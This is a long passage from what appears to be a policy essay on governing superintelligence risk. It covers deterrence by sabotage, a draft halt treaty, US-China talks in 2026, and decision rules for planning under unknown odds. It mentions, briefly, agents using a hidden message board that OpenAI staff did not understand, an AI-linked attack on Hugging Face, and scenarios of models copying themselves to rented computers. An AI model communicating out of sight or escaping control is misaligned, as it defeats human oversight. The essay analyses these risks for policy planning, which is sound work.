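3. Hackers openly attack the data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. The military fires missiles at the data centre or the power station.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

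They think the first three would usually be enough, and compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They also think this form of deterrence already exists, though governments would have to maintain it. They say each side should make its ladder clear to the other, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from one that answers customers' questions. Neither should try to make its data centres invulnerable, because burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could attack it during construction.

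Unlike the other policies, this one is aimed at both worst cases, because it discourages reckless projects as well as bids for dominance. But it adds the risk of a war starting over a data centre.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to estimate whether it would work. He is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, but the numbers are his own. He uses a case in which America is ahead and China does the deterring:

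- China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, America backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The estimates are judgements, not measurements, but multiplying them shows how many things have to go right. Even if Delaney raised each one to 80 per cent, the product would be only about 51 per cent.

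Delaney's most important doubt is about the threshold for an attack. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear missile has been launched, but AI improves gradually. America could add a few thousand chips at a time, and no single addition would seem worth a war. He replies that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired. The reply is fair, but a pilot at least knows whose airspace he is in, while a company might not know that Beijing had decided to stop its next training run.

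Several RAND experts also thought the theory relied on "optimistic assumptions", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Cloud computing lets a developer spread its work over many sites, which makes that work harder to disable. Countries struggled to find out how close their rivals were to a nuclear bomb, and software is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

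Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it helps to hide an attack. But if the victim blames a software bug, the attack only delays the project. The threat works only if the victim recognizes the sabotage, and the victim may then want revenge.

MAIM also requires computer security that keeps out terrorists but not a rival state's spies. Delaney points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work might choose not to protect its laboratories against the most capable attackers. But a spy who can corrupt a model's weights can probably copy them too. If China copied them, it would have the model it was trying to stop, and either country could then lose control of it.

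Whether forcing a delay in superintelligence is worth the risk of war depends on what someone fears most. Delaney notes that it could be worth some risk if researchers have almost no chance of making superintelligence safe without a long delay. If they are likely to succeed anyway, a policy that might end in nuclear war looks much worse.

### An agreement to halt

The people most worried about rogue AI want governments to stop superintelligence by treaty. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

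Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to enforce. People could keep using AI applications that are already safe.

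If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter much who builds it, so the two rivals share an interest in stopping anyone from building it. The plan assumes that the danger is great, that it comes mainly from very large training runs and the research behind them, and that each government can catch the other cheating.

Scher and colleagues concede that political support for such an agreement does not exist yet. They think it would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. A halt would also have costs for everyone who joined:

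- Patients, businesses and scientists would have to wait longer for whatever better AI could do for them.
- Governments would tell researchers what they may not study or publish.
- Foreign inspectors would learn a good deal about each country's data centres, including some that its armed forces use.
- Members would need some way to stop a country that refused to join.

The last of these could be the most dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A treaty enforced this way relies on the same threat as MAIM, although an agreed rule would make it clearer when a country had broken it.

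Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without a way to check, each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret and so continue too. This is the strongest objection to a halt, which is why Scher and colleagues put so much effort into verification.

Checking is more practical than it sounds, at least for now. Brundage explains that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips and the equipment used to produce them, and that a huge data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. He suggests a system modelled on the international inspection of nuclear plants. But he expects China to make more of its own chips, which would make chips harder to count.

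A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer staying under the limit could roughly match GPT-4 after three years and surpass it later. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas.

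### How each side's caution frightens the other

A government can choose a purely defensive policy and still make war more likely. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. Kreps and colleagues apply it to AI, where it might work as follows:

1. Washington fears that China will reach AGI first, so it helps American companies to build larger data centres and restricts China's access to chips.
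2. Beijing cannot tell whether the new data centres will help hospitals or plan cyberattacks, so it assumes the worst.
3. Beijing speeds up its own laboratories and prepares to sabotage American ones.
4. Washington cannot tell what these preparations are for either. It takes them as proof that it was right to worry and speeds up again.
5. Both governments begin to think that they will be weaker next year than they are now, which makes an early attack look safer than waiting.

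This could happen even if neither government wants a war. Beijing could see even a plan to protect data centres against missiles as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because rivals can't see much of what matters. Satellites can count missile silos, but an important advance in AI may be a change to private code, which they can't detect. Companies also lead AI development, so a foreign government may mistake a commercial decision for a military one. She compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

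She concludes that the world would be safer if AGI came quickly, provided that governments could track its progress through published tests and the size of training runs. AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Brundage, by contrast, expects speed itself to cause accidents, because people in a hurry cut corners and have no time to build the hotlines and habits that eventually made the Cold War more stable. One of his examples is a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides respond to each other so fast that a small clash becomes serious before any human intervenes.

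Brundage's argument fits the events of 2026 better. OpenAI's staff had evidence that its agents were using a hidden message board, but restarted the tests without understanding it. The volume's editors note that the dispute may depend on whether competition makes governments and companies less open. It probably does, since a laboratory that expects its rival to copy or sabotage its work has good reason to hide it. Kreps admits that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. Her point about secrecy is still a good one, because a slow race run in secret might be nearly as dangerous as a fast one.

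Kreps and Brundage also mean different things by speed. On Kreps's long timeline, even a fast race might take a decade, while Brundage describes one that ends in 2027.

If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with AGI, the last step of the dilemma is weaker, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to strike early to survive. Losing the race would then be much less terrible than Clayton suggests, and a government could be more careful. But as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly thought China was about to neutralise America's missiles might attack anyway.

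Mueller lists three ways to prevent such an attack. A government can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. The first two may deepen the security dilemma, because they look like preparations for a fight. Reassurance avoids this problem but gives away information or technology that the rival might use to catch up.

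Ordinary arms control works badly for AI because the same system can run a factory or an army, and an inspector who checked it would learn too many secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, perhaps by requiring special hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. This would help Beijing tell a hospital's data centre from an army's, but it would do little about loss of control, because a civilian company's model can escape too.

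### What Washington and Beijing have done

The two governments have been trying to talk about AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The agreement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024, but Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration did not seem very interested in continuing.

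That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. American and Chinese officials were alarmed, and before Trump's visit to China in May they discussed an emergency channel for AI. The first formal dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but also makes it easier to bargain over safety and chips together.

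During Xi's visit later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that the next round would be in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a similar timetable from the White House. A few days later, on 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

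By November Bessent had changed his tone, saying that the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents and that he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. There seems to be no public report of a separate November round of the dialogue.

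Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. This would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the new commitment did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A general could then meet the requirement only formally, by approving a list of targets in ten seconds.

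The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own. The restrictions are a small example of the security dilemma, because they are meant to keep China behind but also give it a reason to stop depending on America.

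The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it has hardly any public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Experts also disagree about what should trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests sending one when an AI agent gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, but many more of them.

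Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Federal reporting practices in the United States are still voluntary. In July, the US government could not have warned anyone promptly about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know it was responsible.

### Whether shared fear makes cooperation easier

A rogue AI would threaten both the United States and China, so it seems natural that they would work together. Brundage writes that each country would be worse off if the other's AI escaped human control. He thinks each might even want the other's leading laboratories to have good security, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.

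A simple model shows when fear helps. Suppose each government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a loss of control at −100 and both sides holding back at 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Racing also carries some risk of losing control, which is higher if both countries race. The table gives the average result for the United States, using invented risks.

| What the countries do | Risk of 5% if one races, 10% if both do | Risk of 15% if one races, 20% if both do |
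|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States races | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Only China races | −14.5 | −23.5 |
| Both race | −10 | −20 |

When the risk is low, Washington does better by racing, whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up at −10, although both would prefer 0. When the risk is high, Washington would rather hold back if it were sure that China would too, so an agreement becomes possible. But if it expects China to race, it still does slightly better by racing (−20 rather than −23.5).

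Fear of losing control of AI won't prevent a race if only one side feels it. If Washington believes the risk is higher and Beijing believes it is lower, Beijing will race anyway, and Washington will race in response. The talks in Switzerland went roughly like this, with the Americans worried about runaway AI and the Chinese about chips. Chinese officials now say more about the danger. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and this one would be more convincing if China also let outsiders see how its companies test their models.

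What governments fear about AI also affects whether they cooperate. Mythos led the two governments to resume talks, but they feared it mainly as a cyberweapon. A government that fears a weapon has reason both to talk about it and to get its own, which may be why the new dialogue and the new chip restrictions came within two months of each other. Fear of a machine that nobody can control should favour cooperation more clearly, but only if leaders doubt their own ability to control it. If each side thinks that only the other's engineers are careless, this fear gives both another reason to try to win the race.

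People who do have such doubts may still keep developing AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". But Meta has competitors, so it faces much the same choice as the countries in the table.

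In the model, two frightened governments could stop racing if they had a reliable way to check on each other. The table is based on the assumption that neither can see what the other is doing until it is too late. If inspectors could spot a secret training run within weeks, a government that held back would have time to catch up, and its loss would be much smaller than 23.5. Delaney recommends research on verification both to people who want to slow the race and to people who want America to win it. The first group needs verification for any agreement, and the second might want that option later if an AI model frightens them more than China does.

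## Choosing a plan when the odds are unknown

The table for Washington and Beijing used invented risks because nobody knows the real chance of losing control of AI. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this kind of ignorance uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, where people can measure the odds, as in roulette. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no good basis for an answer.

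Officials still have to choose a policy, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so. These rules can favour different policies, so two officials who agree about everything AI might do could still disagree about whether to prepare for it.

### Four rules

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the least expected loss. An official multiplies each possible loss by its probability, adds up the results for each policy and picks the policy with the lowest total. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald accepted this as the best solution for someone who knows the probabilities, but pointed out that people usually don't know them.

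Wald thought it generally reasonable for people who don't know the probabilities to choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. Writers on public policy usually call this rule maximin because, stated in terms of gains instead of losses, it means maximising the minimum gain.

The regret rule goes back to Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy would have in the same future. An official works out the largest regret each policy could cause and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that this rule agrees with maximin only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse the two. For example, a disaster that no policy could have lessened causes no regret, however terrible it is. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides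 Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the regret rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and notes that RAND's analysts often use it.

A robust policy does acceptably well in many different futures, even if another policy would do better in some of them. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, describes a RAND method called Robust Decision Making. Analysts test a plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, then redesign and retest it. Researchers can also combine robustness with regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate policy model from published work and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This approach favoured faster emissions cuts, as the title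 indicates.

These rules are unnecessary if one policy is best whatever happens, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a remark that such situations are "rare and uninteresting".

### A worked example

Suppose a government can do nothing, prepare by writing and rehearsing a plan for loss of control, or act as if the worst were certain, for example by halting most AI development for many years. The losses below are invented and include the cost of the policy as well as any damage from AI.

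| Policy | Loss if AI stays controlled | Loss if people lose control | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Prepare | 5 | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| Act as if the worst were certain | 400 | 500 | 500 | 400 |

Acting leads to a loss of 400 even if AI stays controlled, because people go without the medicines and other benefits that better AI would have brought. But its worst possible loss is the smallest of any plan, so an official who follows maximin will act.

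The regret of each option is its loss minus the lowest loss in the same column. If AI stays controlled, doing nothing is best, so preparing has a regret of 5 and acting has a regret of 400. If people lose control, acting is best, so doing nothing has a regret of 500 and preparing has a regret of 100. An official who follows the regret rule will prepare, because the largest regret from preparing is 100, compared with 400 from acting and 500 from doing nothing.

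Expected loss depends on *p*, the probability that people lose control:

- Do nothing: 1,000*p*
- Prepare: 5(1 − *p*) + 600*p* = 5 + 595*p*
- Act: 400(1 − *p*) + 500*p* = 400 + 100*p*

Preparing beats doing nothing when 5 + 595*p* is less than 1,000*p*, so *p* must be more than 5/405, or about 1.2 per cent. It beats acting when 5 + 595*p* is less than 400 + 100*p*, so *p* must be less than 395/495, or about 80 per cent. An official who is sure the chance is between these limits can prepare without settling on an exact figure. Christiano's estimates of 10 per cent and about 50 per cent are inside the range, while Lindsay's "approximately zero" is below it.

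Judging whether a plan is robust requires a standard for acceptable results. Suppose the official will accept any result within 150 of the best one available. Preparing meets that standard in both futures, while doing nothing meets it only if AI stays controlled and acting meets it only if people lose control.

### Whether the plan works

These results depend on the figure of 600, which assumes the plan would prevent about 40 per cent of the damage. If the plan were nearly useless, the loss might instead be 990.

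The expected loss from preparing is then 5 + 985*p*. Preparing beats doing nothing only if *p* is more than 5/15, or about 33 per cent, and beats acting only if *p* is less than 395/885, or about 45 per cent. The largest regret from preparing rises to 490, so an official who follows the regret rule will now act. No policy passes the robustness test in both futures, so RAND's analysts would try to improve the plan.

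If *L* is the total loss when people lose control despite the plan, preparing has the least expected loss when

5 / (1,005 − *L*) < *p* < 395 / (*L* − 105).

The range shrinks as *L* rises and disappears at 993.75. The regret rule favours preparing only if *L* is below 900, that is, if having a plan reduces the total loss by more than a tenth.

Two officials can therefore agree that the chance of losing control is 10 per cent and still disagree about what to do. The one who thinks the plan would reduce the loss to 600 should prepare, while the one who thinks it would reduce the loss only to 990 should do nothing. More argument about forecasts won't help them, but a rehearsal might, for instance by showing whether a foreign hosting firm would close an account in the middle of the night.

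If the plan is useless, that is a reason to act only if acting would work. Suppose other countries ignore the halt, so that if people lose control, the loss after acting is 950 instead of 500. Preparing now then has a maximum regret of 40 even with the useless plan, compared with 50 for doing nothing and 400 for acting. Advocates of a halt or a race need to show that their policy would succeed, just as advocates of planning do.

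### Weaknesses in the rules

Maximin ignores how much a policy loses when things go well. In the original table, an official who followed it would still act even if acting meant a loss of 499 when AI stayed controlled. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, the policy with the smallest worst-case loss also has the smallest expected loss under the least favourable probabilities. In the example, that means assuming people are certain to lose control. Cheney's one percent doctrine did much the same by treating a one percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty.

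A stranger problem with the regret rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a permanent worldwide ban on AI, with a loss of 1,000 if AI would have stayed controlled and 100 if it would not have. The ban has a maximum regret of 1,000, so the official rejects it. But with the ban as an option, the lowest possible loss if AI would not have stayed controlled is now 100. This raises the maximum regret from preparing to 500 and leaves that from acting at 400, so the official switches from preparing to acting.

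Another way to cope with unknown odds is to treat every future as equally likely. With two futures, *p* is 50 per cent and preparing is best. But *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) objects that merely splitting one future into two can change the answer. If an official lists four ways of losing control and only one of keeping it, *p* becomes 80 per cent and acting is very slightly better, with an expected loss of 480 against 481. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal odds "essentially arbitrary".

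Farber prefers a rule that takes a weighted average of each policy's best and worst outcomes. An advantage is that politicians can understand the three questions they have to answer: what is the best plausible case, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should we be? In the example, though, the weight on the worst outcome has exactly the same effect as *p*. An official who gives it a weight of 10 per cent will choose the same policy as one who thinks the chance of losing control is 10 per cent. Someone still has to choose the weight, though the rule makes it clear who is responsible for that judgement.

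In the RAND memorandum *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared the principles behind rival rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. Seventy years later, Farber wrote that decision science still had no agreed solution for uncertain catastrophes.

### When a worst-case rule is reasonable

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. But he thinks it can make sense when officials cannot assign probabilities. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited situations with three features: nobody has reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that person would find hard to accept.

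The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. The first pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be credible, since otherwise anyone could defeat a proposal by imagining a disaster.

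AGI plausibly has two of Rawls's features but not the third, because people care a great deal about what they might gain from it. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. If officials used maximin only when avoiding the worst case required giving up almost nothing, they would hardly need a rule to make the choice.

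Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. In the original example, acting instead of preparing would reduce the worst loss by 100 but add 395 to the loss if AI stayed controlled, which is a poor reason to use maximin. With the useless plan, acting would reduce the worst loss by 490 and still add 395 if AI stayed controlled, so maximin looks much more attractive.

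He also thinks total ignorance is rare. Officials may not know the exact chance of a catastrophe, but they can often say that it is between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent. If the same policy is best throughout that range, they can adopt it without a more precise estimate.

Waiting for more evidence is sometimes better, though Sunstein warns that delay has downsides too. A written plan has an advantage because officials can revise it as they learn more about AI. Waiting is harder to combine with a crash programme, which must start early to be useful.

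### Britain's risk register

Most governments do not use any of these rules in pure form. They list possible disasters, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for those that score highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it is poorly suited to AI.

Their main example is Britain. They say the assessment behind its national risk register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. The government also treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

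The likelihood floor may not matter much, since many forecasts of an AI disaster are far above it. The two-year horizon matters more because, if applied in December 2026, it would include the AGI that Brundage expects but exclude anything that depends on Kreps's much later date. Officials would have to choose between the two forecasters before deciding whether to consider the danger.

The register can also mislead officials about a danger it includes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza topped it from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. COVID-19 was such a disease, and the response was ineffective. A later review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

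This is a fair warning about narrow plans, but it counts against the register less than Mengesha and colleagues suggest. The officials who ranked a pandemic first were right that one might come. Their mistake was to prepare for only one kind of pandemic, just as American officials before September 11 had planned for only one kind of hijacking.

### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with the capabilities a government may need. Armed forces and emergency agencies already plan this way. If a model copies itself to rented computers, for example, someone has to find it, take charge and have the power to shut it down. Officials can work out these needs without estimating how likely such an escape is.

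The first of the method's three stages is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. A careless choice can bias the exercise, as happened with an American list of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose three yes-or-no questions for each class of danger and look for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

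Three such questions give eight combinations. With four classes of danger (loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks), a full set would contain 32 scenarios. The pilot has fewer, and the paper gives the number as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

In the second stage, raters judge each capability against each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. The raters first ask three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

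- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score how well the capability would work and how much harm its use would cause, each on a scale of one to three. Keeping the scores separate prevents a measure that would stop a rogue AI but black out a city from getting a middling average.

The last stage applies different rules to the same ratings. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test.

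| Rule | What the capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Pass the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

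The pilot's no-regret rule is looser than the usual one because it counts only scenarios in which a crisis happens. A capability can therefore score well even if it would be a waste of money if no crisis happened. Under the usual meaning, a no-regret measure in the worked example would have to beat doing nothing in both columns. Preparing narrowly fails that test because it costs 5 if AI stays controlled, but fixing hospital software could pass.

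### What the pilot found

Most of the rules produced similar rankings, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one by itself. Mobilising institutions passed that test in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32 per cent, the highest share.

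If a larger study found the same agreement, a government could begin work before deciding how cautious to be. Some agreement is unsurprising, however, because all five rules require a capability to help at least partly. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking the government's existing contacts with AI companies and allies.

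Loss of control was the most demanding kind of crisis. Some of its scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any. If a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. In the worked example, a plan that saved its full 405 only 28 per cent of the time would save about 114 on average. Preparing would then have the least expected loss when *p* was between about 4 and 50 per cent, compared with between 1.2 and 80 per cent for the original plan.

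A real response may be less likely to fail because one capability is missing. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, the team chose the most severe one, which probably increased the number of capabilities needed. Responding to two copies on rented computers might require much less than responding to a global outbreak. Improving one capability could also limit the damage even if the response fell short.

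Mengesha and colleagues warn that their results are only illustrative. They rated just 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and gave the scores themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Even with more raters, the method would not show how to divide a budget, which capabilities a particular government already has, or when to start investing. The results would also still depend on the choice of scenarios. Including more cyberattacks, for example, would make capabilities for dealing with them look more valuable.

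The team also compared its scenarios with five possible worlds for 2030 described by the British government. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, but most could not happen in a world of slow AI progress. A minister who firmly expected slow progress would therefore have a reason to spend less on this work. She would still need some view about AI to use the method, even though she wouldn't have to estimate the odds of each scenario.

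### Eight worlds and a base case

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman propose an alternative that relies more on forecasts. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Each question has two possible answers, so together they define eight possible worlds.

Policymakers who follow Sullivan and Feldman's method choose the most likely world as a base case, then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in more dangerous worlds, even ones they consider unlikely. They also ask which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

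For example, if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls on advanced chips as far as the government could enforce them. If copying is easy because China has developed its own chips and the equipment around them, the controls are almost useless. Officials who favour the controls therefore need to explain why they think copying is hard.

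A new Manhattan Project would do much worse on this test. Sullivan and Feldman think the government might have to consider one in the first of those worlds, but probably wouldn't need one if China were not racing. It would also be expensive to reverse. A rehearsed response to an escaped model would be useful in several worlds, and officials could drop it at little cost.

In the worked example, someone whose base case is that AI stays controlled would start with a plan to do nothing. Testing that plan against a worse world would show a possible loss of 1,000, which preparing would reduce to 600 at a cost of 5. Preparing is a sensible hedge, and it does not require the government to rebuild its whole strategy around the worst case.

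The framework has a serious gap, however, because none of its three questions covers whether people can control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control within some of the worlds, and say that a later version might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence if the technology were close. But a government that waited until then to add the question might have little time to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues include loss of control from the start, though they give less attention to how China would respond to each measure.

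The two methods could be useful for different decisions. Choosing a main policy towards China requires some view of which world is most likely, but contingency plans do not all have to assume that world. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of their eight worlds. This would be a lot of work, but many of the plans could share the same telephone numbers, legal powers and technical staff.

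### A tiny chance of an unlimited loss

The strongest philosophical objection to worst-case planning is that it could justify almost anything. If a rogue AI could kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing, the loss might be so large that even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any sacrifice made to prevent it.

If the losses in the "lose control" column of the original table were a million times larger, acting now would have a lower expected loss than preparing whenever 395(1 − *p*) was less than 100,000,000*p*, or when *p* was more than about one in 250,000. The regret rule would also favour acting, as maximin already did. A government that reasoned like this could halt AI for years because of a danger that almost certainly didn't exist.

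If the official treats the loss as infinite, every policy that leaves some danger has an infinite expected loss, so the official cannot use expected loss to tell a good policy from a bad one.

One reply is that drastic action can cause catastrophes too, as it did in Iraq. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that taking precautions against every risk would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". Suppose enforcing a halt carried a one in 10,000 chance of a war as bad as losing control of AI. If the chance of losing control were only one in 250,000, the halt would add far more danger than it removed.

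This reply does not cover policies that are merely expensive. Against those, Sunstein argues that a government faces many possible catastrophes. Suppose it knows of 20 with unknown odds, and could eliminate each one at a high price. If it paid to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for ordinary dangers, including some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. An argument for unlimited spending on one catastrophe applies equally to the other 19, and the government cannot pay for them all.

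Gardiner's requirement that the threat be credible would shorten the list, but it also reintroduces some judgement of probability. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must think its probability is very low. But an official can be confident that one danger deserves attention and another doesn't without assigning a probability to either, so the problem is smaller than it seems. Since the attack on Hugging Face, there has been a reasonable case for including loss of control on the list.

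Governments can more directly limit what the worst-case argument justifies by capping what they will spend and what side effects they will accept. According to Farber, Sunstein recommends a version of the precautionary principle with a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost. In the example, a government might refuse to spend more than 10 on any one speculative catastrophe. It could then prepare, which costs 5, but not act, which costs 400, however large the imagined loss.

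The government needs a limit on total spending as well as a limit per catastrophe, because preparing for 200 catastrophes at 5 each would cost 1,000, as much as the original disaster. It should spend first on measures that help with several dangers, which is where the no-regret rule is most useful.

The limit on side effects is harder to apply to the most extreme scenarios, because the measures they require may be among the most harmful. In the pilot, four capabilities were needed only in the existential scenarios: containing computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. A government that refused to consider any measure with severe side effects might have nothing left for a real emergency. But a government can prepare a plan for a shutdown and require much stronger evidence to use it than to write it.

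These limits are a reasonable response to unreliable numbers. Nobody can measure a chance of one in 250,000 for an event that has never happened, and a small error in that estimate would change the answer completely. Someone who takes the chance of extinction seriously may still find the limits arbitrary, since a loss of 100 billion future lives does not get any smaller when a budget runs out. But the limits leave room for more expensive measures if the evidence improves. An advocate of a long halt would then have to show that the danger was likely enough, and the halt effective enough, to be worth its cost, instead of relying on the size of the worst case.

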